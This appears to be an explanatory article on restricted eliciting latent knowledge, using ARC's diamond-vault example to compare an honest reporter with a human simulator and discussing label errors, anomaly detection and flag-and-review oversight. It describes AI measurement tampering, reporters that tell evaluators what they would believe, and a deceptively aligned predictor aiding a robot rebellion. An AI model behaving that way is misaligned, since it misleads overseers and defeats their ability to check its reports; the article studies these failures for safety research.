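# Narrow Eliciting Latent Knowledge Restricted to the Training Distribution

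## What the reporter is asked to do, and on which inputs

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including on matters where no person can check the answer. It took its present form at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). "Latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to an operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't read the laser points, so the shapes of nearby objects are latent for the operator, while the drone's software may estimate them fairly well.

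The restricted version of ELK requires the system to answer honestly only on inputs similar to those on which people taught it to answer. Its behaviour on other inputs doesn't count for or against it. Most of the disagreement about whether this version is worth having is about which inputs count as similar, and defining that precisely requires names for the parts of the system.

### The vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. Its core is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People can't follow most of the sequences, but they can judge whether the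 forecast footage looks good, and another model can learn to predict their judgements. A planner searches through many sequences and picks the one whose forecast scores best.

The weakness is that a sequence that feeds the camera a still picture of the diamond scores as well as one that stops the thief. ARC thinks it sensible for the owner to install more cameras but doesn't want to rely on them, because extra sensors may fail against a sophisticated enough plan and they leave people in a permanent contest with their own security system.

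But the predictor could hardly have forecast the doctored footage correctly unless something in its computation reflected the doctoring. So ARC proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the planner drops that sequence, however good the footage looks, and the owner doesn't need to understand how the theft would have worked.

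In the most explicit version of the set-up, the predictor has three learned parts. The first gives a distribution p(*z* | *b*, *a*) over internal states *z*, given the footage *b* from before the actions and the actions *a*. Each internal state is a list of numbers encoding what the model expects to happen. The second part, p(*z* | *b*, *a*, *f*), updates this distribution using the footage *f* from after the actions. The third, p(*f* | *z*), predicts the later footage from an internal state. The reporter is a function R(*q*, *z*) that takes a question *q* and an internal state *z* and returns an answer.

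ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues instead list signs that together make a strong case that a predictor knows the answer to a question. The question is about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks that thing, and this tracking is part of why the predictor forecasts well. If a predictor gets the footage right because an internal feature detects that a diamond was swapped for a fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still there, then the reporter has failed on any reasonable reading of "know".

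### An honest reporter and an imitator

Suppose the predictor and the owner both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which evidence about some of them changes the probabilities of the rest. ARC doesn't claim that real models work this neatly, only that a training method shouldn't fail if one did. The predictor's variables may be very different from a person's. It might have one variable for each position in space, recording what is there, while the owner has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

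A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's model of the world into the owner's. It goes through the positions, finds the diamond, and sets the owner's variable to match. A human simulator extracts only the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor, runs the owner's reasoning on them, and returns whatever the owner would have concluded. A table in ARC's *ELK prize results* compares the two. When the footage shows the diamond in place and it is there, both reporters answer yes. When the footage is the same but the diamond is gone, the human simulator still answers yes and the direct translator answers no. ARC named the mapping from an AI's model of the world to a person's as the core difficulty when it announced the 2021 work, and the direct translator is a reporter that gets this mapping right.

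Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes. That is, the answer *y* is honest if Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every alternative *ŷ*, where *o* is what the system observes and Pr is the probability the system assigns, which may differ from the true one. If a thief fools the predictor along with everyone else, a direct translator will give a false but honest "yes".

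Friedl and colleagues also generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the checker, whether a person or an automated grader, would judge true. But they assume that the system and its developers share one set of variables, so they don't have to translate positions in space into "in a robber's pack", which is half the difficulty in the vault example.

### The restricted problem, stated exactly

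People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. In ARC's baseline, they let a weak AI run the vault, one whose actions they can follow from the footage and the action sequence. The weak AI may occasionally try to tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that nobody misses it. The labelled cases can therefore include thefts and tampering, but not a theft that would fool the people labelling them. In every other case, the direct translator and the human simulator agree.

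Let *x* be a situation (the footage so far plus actions), and let *z*(*x*) be the predictor's internal state for it. Let *D* be the labelled distribution over pairs (*x*, *q*) of a situation and a question. People draw the reporter's training cases from *D* and attach correct answers to them. Restricted ELK is the problem of finding a training procedure that yields a reporter R such that, on a new pair drawn from *D*, with probability close to 1, R(*q*, *z*(*x*)) is not an answer that the predictor unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer. This test for a bad answer comes from ARC, whose full problem applies it to any *x* the predictor can process.

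The test inputs must be fresh, because otherwise a reporter could pass by memorising its training cases. *D* also covers questions as well as situations. If a reporter's labelled cases all concern the diamond's location, it is not guaranteed to answer correctly when the owner asks whether the night guard is still in the building, even on an ordinary evening like those in the training set.

The requirement that answers be correct matters more than it seems to. If the labels contain mistakes that a reporter can learn to reproduce, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it makes the same mistakes. ARC mostly sets this possibility aside to study the harder case of perfect labels, and the same assumption applies to the restricted problem.

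### Labelled cases, the predictor's data, and the inputs met in use

In restricted ELK, "training distribution" refers only to the labelled cases used to train the reporter. These are usually far fewer and tamer than the large body of footage and actions used to train the predictor. Once the vault is running, the planner will also give the predictor situations that may come from neither distribution.

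Restricted ELK requires honesty only on inputs where people can check the reporter's answers, and requiring it on all of the predictor's training data would be a different problem. Suppose the predictor learned from ten years of recordings, and on one night in those years a thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy between two frames of video. Nobody noticed, but the copy scatters the dawn light slightly differently, and the predictor came to represent the swap because doing so improved its forecasts of a few thousand pixels. An honest reporter would have to answer that the diamond is gone, but no one could supply the label that teaches it to. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is in place. This is ARC's original difficulty, even though that night is in the predictor's training distribution.

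*D* has to consist of cases that people label correctly, and having people label a sample of recordings that seem easy may not achieve this. ARC's explicit version of the training procedure takes roughly this approach. It draws the reporter's situations from the predictor's own dataset and has a person pose a question about each that they think has an unambiguous answer. But anyone watching the recording of that night would think the question about the diamond unambiguous and would answer it wrongly, so selecting questions by the person's confidence would not exclude such a theft.

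The inputs the reporter meets in use depend on who or what is running the vault. If the owner let only the weak AI choose the actions, the inputs would closely resemble the labelled cases. With a strong planner they may not, because it searches a great many action sequences and keeps those with the best-looking forecasts, however unfamiliar they are. An input unlike the labelled distribution is novel, but that alone does not mean anything is wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about weather reports in which temperatures average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5. Reports from a hotter country, averaging 20°C with a standard deviation of 4, are a shift in distribution, and so are reports from a jammed wind gauge that always reads "no wind", but only the jammed gauge makes the reports misleading. Restricted ELK gives no assurance in either case.

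### What "narrow" limits

Writers on ELK use the word "narrow" for different limits, and one can accept any of them without the others.

ARC's "narrow" is a limit on questions. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Christiano and colleagues work through some borderline examples. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, atom by atom, it's unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, so narrow elicitation needn't settle it. If someone removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical-looking one in its place, then "it's the same chair, nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong. It stays plainly wrong even if the swap relied on principles that no person understands. The chair example shows that ARC's limit leaves the inputs wide open: the question is homely, and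 the situation behind it can be as alien as you like. The same holds when ARC considers training a separate reporter for one fixed question. A single question may still meet any situation at all. (ARC limits the questions partly for method's sake and partly because it thinks there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. An AI that reliably keeps people safe leaves them time to work out the harder questions themselves.)

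In 2023, a team at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, used the phrase "average-case narrow ELK" in its work on measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the sensors or checks show success although it hasn't achieved the outcome. The team claimed that a method for detecting such tampering would solve average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases, specifically those where people can measure the outcome reliably if nothing interferes with the measurements. It used "narrow" in ARC's sense but didn't formally define "average-case". The natural contrast is with ARC's aim of finding a strategy that works in the worst case, however training happens to shape the model. The team's other remarks fit this reading. It could tolerate some tampering as long as detection learns from the failures and drives them towards zero, and it treated single catastrophic actions as a separate problem.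 So "average-case" relaxes how often the method may fail without shrinking the range of inputs. In the team's set-up, people have a trusted set of cases known to be free of tampering, and the detector has to work on a wider untrusted set where tampering may occur. Restricted ELK doesn't require a method to work beyond familiar cases in this way.

The limit on inputs is the remaining sense of "narrow", and no author seems to have defined it under that name. Friedl and colleagues come closest to a formal statement. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables that includes the system's decisions and its training reward, and changes of circumstance as interventions on the graph. Developers have a set *S* of distributions available for training, strictly smaller than the set *I* of all possible ones. Friedl and colleagues require an honest system to answer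 honestly under every distribution in *I*. Replacing *I* with *S* gives a slightly stricter form of restricted ELK, since it allows no dishonest answers within *S*. They don't pursue that version, and their impossibility theorem is about the rest of *I*. Under the theorem, a training strategy that is indifferent between systems equally capable on *S* may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator is always right within *S* but errs somewhere outside it.

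A year after posing the problem, ARC considered a similar limit in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Christiano writes there that for ELK it is "absolutely necessary to generalize OOD" (out of distribution), meaning to inputs unlike the training set. By that standard the restricted problem isn't really ELK. For other uses he allows something weaker. If a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, for example, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and have people oversee them. Restricted ELK would fit into such an arrangement, but it doesn't include a way to flag those situations, because a reporter can satisfy the definition perfectly without indicating whether a situation resembles its labelled cases.

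## Why the honest reporter and the human simulator agree on the training cases

Under the restricted definition, only a reporter's answers on familiar inputs count, and on those inputs a human simulator can give the same answers as a direct translator. Both supporters and critics of the restricted problem accept this, and one question and a handful of cases are enough to show it.

### Four kinds of night

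Suppose the question is "Is the diamond still in the vault?" On a quiet night, the diamond stays in its place and the footage shows it there. In an open theft, a thief carries it off in full view of the camera. In a clumsy tampering, the thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one, but the photograph slips and the camera records an empty pedestal. In an undetectable tampering, the photograph stays up, and a person could not tell from the footage or the list of actions that it is there.

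| Kind of night | Truth | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6,000 |
| Open theft | no | no | no | no | 3,000 |
| Clumsy tampering | no | no | no | no | 1,000 |
| Undetectable tampering | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |

A person labelled the 10,000 nights by watching the footage, and every label is correct. The human simulator matches all the labels because it repeats the reasoning that produced them. The direct translator matches them too, because it translates the predictor's view of where the diamond is, and on these nights that view is also correct.

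Training compares reporters by their loss, which measures how badly their answers fit the labels. If the loss is the share of labelled cases a reporter gets wrong, both reporters score 0/10,000. The labels therefore don't determine which one training produces, and another million nights of the same kinds would leave both losses at zero.

If the owner will only ever ask about quiet nights, open thefts and clumsy tamperings, either reporter will answer correctly, so the owner doesn't need to know which one training produced. The restriction makes the ambiguity harmless but doesn't resolve it. A direct translator and a human simulator would both certainly have a perfect training record, so by Bayes' rule that record doesn't change the odds between them.

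The same thing happens in an example from Friedl and colleagues, where a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If every label is right, "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" are both optimal policies on the training examples. The two policies give different answers on adversarial code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution, and their impossibility theorem starts from this ambiguity.

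### What decides between them when the losses are equal

Training procedures reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called inductive bias. A bias towards simplicity could favour the direct translator, which needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to the person's, over the human simulator, which needs a whole working model of how a person reasons. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the size of the mapping depends on the predictor, while the size of the model of the person doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the mapping may be larger.

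They work this out for an imaginary world that runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain those counts with a short list of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. To say whether an object is at a given spot, the honest reporter must store the object's exact pattern of cells. That pattern is short for a five-cell object, but as objects grow to many thousands of cells, it gets longer faster than the rules people use to predict how objects behave. Past some size, the human simulator is the simpler program.

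The comparison can also favour the honest reporter. ARC has proposed several toy versions of ELK, including a small grid in which a robot pushes rocks around to protect a diamond from a robber, while two cameras and a pressure plate record what happens. ARC sees "very little reason" to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in these versions, and it expects straightforward training on labelled cases to work. This was a prediction, not an experimental result. In both examples, which reporter training produces depends on the relative complexity of the two, and an owner can't observe that by looking only at answers on the labelled distribution.

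### What the argument assumes

The agreement depends on correct labels, unambiguous questions, later inputs from the same range as the labelled ones, and a predictor that is right wherever people are right. Wrong labels damage the agreement most and need a separate calculation, which comes after the other conditions.

Ambiguous questions can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, and the owner asks whether it is still the same diamond. The labellers have to answer, and they may get into the habit of saying yes. The human simulator learns this habit, but the direct translator has no plain fact to translate and may say either yes or no. Christiano and colleagues treat any such arbitrariness in people's answers as a kind of labelling error,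 since a simulator can copy it but a translator can't. Degrees of confidence cause the same problem. If the person thinks it 90% likely that the diamond is safe and the predictor's estimate is 97%, then rewarding the reporter for saying 90% favours the human simulator.

The restriction requires later inputs to come from the same range as the training cases, but that range can end in a surprising place. ARC imagines a thief who takes one second to put up a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are physically almost identical, but people can label only the ninth correctly. The human simulator reports the theft nine times and then abruptly answers that the diamond is there, while the direct translator's answers barely change. So the two reporters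 may disagree on an input that is physically very close to the labelled cases.

It's easy to overlook the condition on the predictor, because the predictor is supposed to be the better-informed party. But suppose the owner has looked at this diamond every day for thirty years and knows a tiny flaw near its edge. A thief leaves a copy without the flaw. The owner sees the difference in the footage and correctly labels the case "no". The predictor forecasts the footage well enough without treating the flaw as the mark of a particular stone, and its internal state simply records a diamond on the pedestal. The direct translator then answers yes, which is honest and false, and training counts it as an error. The human simulator runs the owner's reasoning on the same footage and answers no. With a few hundred cases like this one, training would favour the human simulator although every label was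 correct. (On these cases the owner would also be better off with it.)

Christiano and colleagues note a related problem when people operate the vault themselves and label their own attempts at tampering. An operator may think of a trick that the predictor also misses, and the correct label then counts against the direct translator. However, their explicit training procedure relaxes the condition somewhat. The reporter works from an internal state that the predictor computes after processing the later footage, so the predictor only has to recognize the theft once the camera has recorded it, not foresee it.

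Friedl and colleagues prove a formal counterpart. In suitable environments, if a system is in a position to guess a variable correctly, there is a level of capability above which its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Below that level, honest answers can be false, so rewarding true answers is no longer the same as rewarding honest ones. Restricted ELK requires honest and true answers to coincide only on the labelled distribution. This is a much weaker requirement, since people find those cases easy, but the example of the thirty-year owner shows that it isn't guaranteed to hold.

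### Ten wrong labels

Suppose that ten nights of undetectable tampering slip into the training set, bringing it to 10,010 cases. The person watching the footage sees nothing wrong and labels all ten "yes". The human simulator also answers yes on the ten, so its loss is still zero. The direct translator answers no on all ten and has a loss of 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. This difference in loss favours the human simulator, even though it comes entirely from the direct translator's ten correct answers.

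How much ten wrong labels matter depends on the inductive bias. Suppose that each reporter assigns 99% probability to the answer it favours. Each wrong label is then 99 times as probable under the human simulator as under the direct translator, so ten of them favour the human simulator by a factor of 99^10, which is about 10^20, or roughly 66 bits. An idealised learner that trades fit against description length would still choose the direct translator if its description were more than 66 bits shorter than the human simulator's. Each further wrong label would increase the required difference by another 6.6 bits. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows why the same number of wrong labels can lead to the human simulator in one setting and not in another.

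Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument when they set label errors aside. If a training method is biased towards the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it should also learn the honest reporter when the data are very slightly imperfect, though nobody can say how large this margin of error is before finding such a method. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem that leaves no margin: if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means optimal under every distribution, and an optimal system never accepts ten avoidable penalties in exchange for a shorter description. The margin therefore exists only to the extent that real training falls short of the optimum.

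Random labeling mistakes matter less. If the person presses the wrong key on 20 of the 6,000 quiet nights, both reporters disagree with the same 20 labels, so neither fits the labels better.

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues estimate the error rates that training could tolerate. If 10,000 labelled cases are enough to train the honest reporter, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do, because the training set will probably contain no errors. If training takes a billion cases, the rate has to be around 10^-9. At exactly that rate, the chance of a billion clean labels is still only about 37%, so it would have to be lower. They think people could reach such rates with realistic levels of care and paranoia, but they worry about the cost of being that careful with every case.

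These very low rates are for the full problem, where the aim is to get the direct translator. The restricted problem is much less demanding. If training on the 10,010 nights produces the human simulator, it will answer wrongly on about one in a thousand fresh nights from the same mixture, which may well count as honest "with probability close to 1". But those errors are all on nights of undetectable tampering, and the reporter misses every such night. The 99.9% accuracy therefore shouldn't give much comfort to an owner who cares about thefts rather than averages.

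### Remedies for bad labels

The simplest remedy in the appendix is a more forgiving loss. For each of the reporter's answers, the training procedure generates an alternative. The loss is 1 if a person is confident that the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise, so the reporter is not penalized for habits of wording or small differences in confidence. However, few forecasts are unambiguously bad. Even if the diamond does stay in the vault, a forecast of 10% may not have been definitely worse than one of 90%. Christiano and colleagues address this by having the reporter describe one definite world, drawn from the predictor's range of possible worlds, in which the diamond is either there or not.

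A forgiving loss doesn't help with the ten mislabelled nights, because the person who labelled them was confident. For those, the appendix suggests training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be mistaken. The critic only has to make the person unsure, not prove that there was a theft. An unsure person withholds the label, so the case drops out of the training set and the two reporters are tied again. Christiano and colleagues consider this a fairly easy task for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will think happened. They admit that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could perhaps make a person doubt anything, and count on other alignment techniques to prevent that.

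A reporter that learns from fewer cases also helps, since fewer labels leave fewer chances for error. An obvious way to reduce the number of labels needed is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor. But a predictor that has learned to forecast footage of people already contains a model of how people behave, so sharing could make the human simulator easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues also expect ELK to be hardest when the direct translator is complex relative to the predictor, and a complex reporter probably needs a lot of data.

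They also suggest looking for the labels that decide the outcome. If ten cases out of 10,010 make training produce one reporter instead of the other, those ten should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers about confusing situations. Influence functions, a method for estimating how much each training example changes a model's answers, could identify them. People could then relabel them more carefully or throw them away. This works best if training is already biased towards the honest reporter and the bad labels overturn that bias.

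Not everyone regards label errors as the secondary difficulty. Christiano and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, is tentatively optimistic about the problem for present-day machine learning but expects it to return with sufficiently powerful systems, because the best way to predict labels will always involve modelling whoever produced them.

A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), would train a language model on oversight ranging from poor to good, to draw on what the model knows about an ideal evaluator once it is in use. In the vault example, the reporter would learn how a hurried viewer, a careful viewer and somebody who had walked into the vault would each label a night, and would then have to answer as a still better-placed judge. Such labels would rule out a reporter that can imitate only one viewer, but they would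 not distinguish a reporter that reads the predictor's knowledge from one that extrapolates how viewers' mistakes shrink as their information improves.

### The many other reporters that fit

Many reporters besides these two fit the labelled cases. Suppose that, besides the labelled kinds of night, there are 20 kinds that nobody can label reliably, and the reporter has to answer yes or no on each. It can do this in 2^20 (1,048,576) ways, all compatible with perfect answers on the labelled cases. The direct translator and the human simulator give two different patterns among these.

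Most of the other reporters that fit the training cases are too contrived to worry about. Christiano and colleagues mention one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation, which penalises needless complexity, to deal with reporters like that. They worry about reporters that use a sensible method but happen to give wrong answers in cases that nobody can label.

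One such reporter appears when people try to remove the ambiguity by widening the labelled set. Suppose a trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and labels the results from first-hand knowledge. Suppose also that there are a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the footage is genuine. The labels now separate the direct translator, which gets such cases right, from a reporter that imitates the viewer, which gets them wrong. But a third reporter could reason in human concepts, check all hundred vulnerabilities, and also match every label. The predictor would have missed any trick this reporter missed, so the direct translator would do no better. The third reporter would fail on an attack that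 uses physics no person understands, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. No operator could have planned such an attack, so the labelled set would not include one.

ARC collected further examples from a contest for ways to train honest reporters, which received 197 proposals. Some proposals would reward a reporter for sensitivity to the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the actions and forecast footage. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the histories that a person would think possible given the footage. On a labelled case, the footage leaves only one credible history, so the reporter answers correctly whatever the seed. Other proposals would search the reporter for signs of human-like reasoning. A human simulator with scrambled internals defeats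 that search and gives the same answers as an unscrambled one.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* usefully groups many of these as reporters that compute the answer from the predictor's inputs instead of reading it from the predictor, as was hoped. On this view, the human simulator has learned to answer questions at a human level and has no source for the answers to harder ones, so it's a mistake to think of it as trying to please people. Label errors complicate this, because the more human biases the data contain, the more likely a reporter is to learn to predict people's opinions as such. The view also implies that reporters that compute their own answers would generalise only a little beyond their training questions. That is plausible, but the paper offers no experiment to support it.

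For the restricted problem, the number of candidate reporters doesn't matter much. Statistical error bounds limit how often a reporter will be wrong on new cases from the labelled distribution, and they apply equally whether the reporter translates, simulates or picks histories at random.

### True answers and honest mechanisms

When the human simulator says on a quiet night that the diamond is in the vault, its answer is true. If the predictor and reporter count as a single system, the answer is also honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because the predictor assigns it the highest probability. Their definition compares an answer with a belief, regardless of how the system produced the answer. The human simulator therefore always meets the definition on the labelled distribution and fails it only on cases outside that distribution.

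An honest mechanism also requires the reporter's answer to depend on what the predictor represents about the diamond. If we held the actions and the forecast footage fixed and changed the part of the predictor's internal state that records where the diamond is, the direct translator's answer would change and the human simulator's would not. Running this check would require knowing which part of the internal state records the diamond's position, and an owner who knew that would have little need for a reporter.

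ARC gives examples from language models where two different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model doesn't know the right answer, or because the model knows it and is portraying a character who doesn't. The text is the same either way, so checking it against the facts doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. Similarly, testing a reporter on labelled nights can establish that its answers are true, but evidence about the mechanism has to come from inside the model or from nights outside the labelled set.

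## The case for the restricted problem: honest answers on familiar inputs, people for the rest

A supporter of the restricted problem can concede that nobody may ever know whether a given reporter translates the predictor's knowledge or predicts a person's verdict. The supporter wants true, easily obtained answers over a known range of inputs, and people to handle whatever falls outside it. The value of this depends on how wide the range can be. In the vault example, the range has looked narrow so far because the person labelling the nights has mostly worked from footage.

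### Checks that people can make but can't afford

An obvious objection is that a reporter guaranteed to be right only where people can judge tells them nothing they couldn't have found out themselves. This confuses the cases people *can* judge with the cases they *do* judge. Suppose that a jeweller goes into the vault each morning, takes the stone off the pedestal and tests it. The visit takes four hours, and the verdict is right even if a photograph hung in front of the lens all night. Ten thousand visits take 40,000 hours, or about twenty person-years, which is expensive but possible. Checking every plan that the planner considers is not possible. At 100,000 plans a night, a single night's planning would need 400,000 hours. A reporter trained on the 10,000 visits can answer about all of them. It can also answer before the vault carries a plan out, whereas the jeweller has to wait until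 morning. (The training cases have to represent the plans under consideration, so the owner must carry out a random sample of them, including some that lose the diamond. A spare vault and a cheaper stone would be wise.)

The jeweller's labels, like the trusted operator's, count against a reporter that imitates the viewer. They don't count against the direct translator or a reporter that predicts what the jeweller would find. Those two give different answers only about a theft that would fool the jeweller as well, so the ambiguity remains but is limited to such thefts.

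Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when a model produces it for different reasons than those behind its outputs on trusted cases. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) imagines a small company staffed entirely by AI systems. Its owner wants profits but nothing illegal, and a human auditor inspects it regularly. For a few cases, the owner monitors the company so closely that nobody could have fooled the auditor, and these cases form the trusted set. When a detector later flags some activity, the auditor investigates it far more thoroughly than would be practical every time. The cost of checking is a common concern in the field. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, lists the cost of frequent human evaluation as one of two practical challenges behind scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems as they outgrow human checking.

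The owner can also test the reporter, which is a large part of the appeal. Suppose the jeweller checks 3,000 fresh nights from the labelled distribution and the reporter was right about all of them. If its true error rate were 0.1%, it would get all 3,000 right only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05), so the owner can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Nobody can run the same test on thefts that would fool the jeweller.

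But an error rate is an average over all the plans. Even at 0.1%, a hundred of the night's 100,000 plans could get a wrong answer, and a planner that searches for the best-looking plan may well choose one of those. The jeweller therefore has to keep checking the plans the planner chooses, which takes one visit a day.

### The flag-and-review procedure

In a reply to a comment on his introduction, Jenner separates two jobs for a detector. The easier job allows it to flag anything unlike the trusted cases, while the harder one requires it to pass some unfamiliar inputs as normal. He thinks the easier job is already useful, mainly against rare failures with high stakes. A model that misbehaves once in a million outputs has about a 99% chance of showing nothing in 10,000 random labelled cases, but anyone who examined the right output closely might see the problem at once, so it is enough for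 the detector to show people where to look. Jenner adds that if a person can establish with enough effort that nobody tampered, the trusted range might become so broad that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. He says this doesn't deal with cases that people can't supervise at all, which need something more. One informal taxonomy of approaches to ELK has a class for this combination of detection within the familiar range and intensive supervision of the anomalies.

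Combined with a reporter, this gives a procedure:

1. People label a broad range of cases at high cost. They draw cases at random from what they expect the system to meet, stage the rare and nasty ones on purpose, and leave out any case whose label they doubt.
2. They train a reporter on most of the labelled cases and test it on the rest.
3. In use, a novelty check compares each input with the labelled ones. If the input is familiar, the reporter's answer stands. Otherwise the check flags the input, and nobody relies on the answer.
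4. While a flagged case waits, the system falls back on a cautious default. In the vault, the planner drops the plan and uses one that has worked before.
5. People investigate the flagged case with as much effort as it takes.
6. They add the new label to the training set, retrain the reporter and update the check, so that similar inputs count as familiar from then on.

The whole procedure depends on the third step, and it is an open question how well anyone can recognise novelty in time. That step also determines how much staff time the reviews take. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases a week and each review takes four hours. If the check flags 2% of cases, the reviews take 80 hours a week, or two full-time employees. If it flags 20%, they take twenty employees, and the owner may doubt that the AI system is worth using.

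In ARC's version of the cautious default, if the forecast of a safe diamond could plausibly rest on anything other than the normal reasons, the planner treats it as tampering and looks for another plan. ARC points out that the planner can still use plans people haven't thought of, because the detector checks only why the diamond will appear on camera. In many cases that reason stays ordinary (light bouncing off a stone that hasn't moved) even though the plan that kept the stone there is beyond any human's understanding. Critics of the restriction focus on how often a good plan would also need a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera.

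For some purposes, people don't need an answer about the flagged case. ARC's main example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. ARC imagines a video predictor whose only goal is more paperclips and which, once in use, makes false predictions to help a robot rebellion. If a detector flags the first false prediction early enough for the developers to act, they can shut the model down and retrain it on that case, even without a reporter that answers honestly about the rebellion.

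### Whether the requests for help die down

Retraining is supposed to widen the range of familiar inputs until few need a person, but it isn't obvious that this ever happens. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the question mathematically. An agent receives a sequence of inputs, and for each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole sequence. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking.

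The agent can transfer what it learns under an assumption called local generalization. The assumption is that doing in situation *x* what the mentor would do in situation *x′* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖, where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between the situations and *L* is a constant. Even with this assumption, the first result is that, in general, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

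The second result is the one supporters of the restricted problem need. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules that an agent could learn when mistakes do no lasting damage, then there is an algorithm that asks for help at a rate falling towards zero as the sequence gets longer, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension (roughly, there is a limit to how many inputs the rules can sort in every possible way) and that no adversary can choose the inputs too precisely.

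*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet next, and which have to earn rewards as well as avoid irreversible mistakes. The agent is never reset after a mistake, and the number of possible situations is infinite. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when a situation is unlike its earlier ones, so this is close to a formal model of flag-and-review.

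The guarantee takes effect slowly. The bound on the agent's total shortfall over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions of the space of situations. The bound on the average shortfall per step therefore shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Halving it takes sixteen times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many (2^22) with ten, and a description of a night in the vault has far more than ten dimensions. This is a worst-case bound, and real situations may vary in far fewer ways than their descriptions allow. Still, the theorem supports the claim that asking *can* become rare much better than the claim that it will do so at an affordable cost.

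### When no single mistake is a disaster

The owner doesn't need to recognise novel inputs in time if the situation is low-stakes. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a low-stakes situation as one where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods far longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Among other things, AI systems must be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources faster than retraining can change them.

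Suppose the vault holds umbrellas. In spring, thieves start using a new trick, and the reporter gives wrong answers on a few dozen nights. The morning stocktake shows what is missing, so the owner retrains the reporter on those nights, and it starts answering correctly. The labelled distribution now includes the new inputs, and the owner has lost a few hundred umbrellas.

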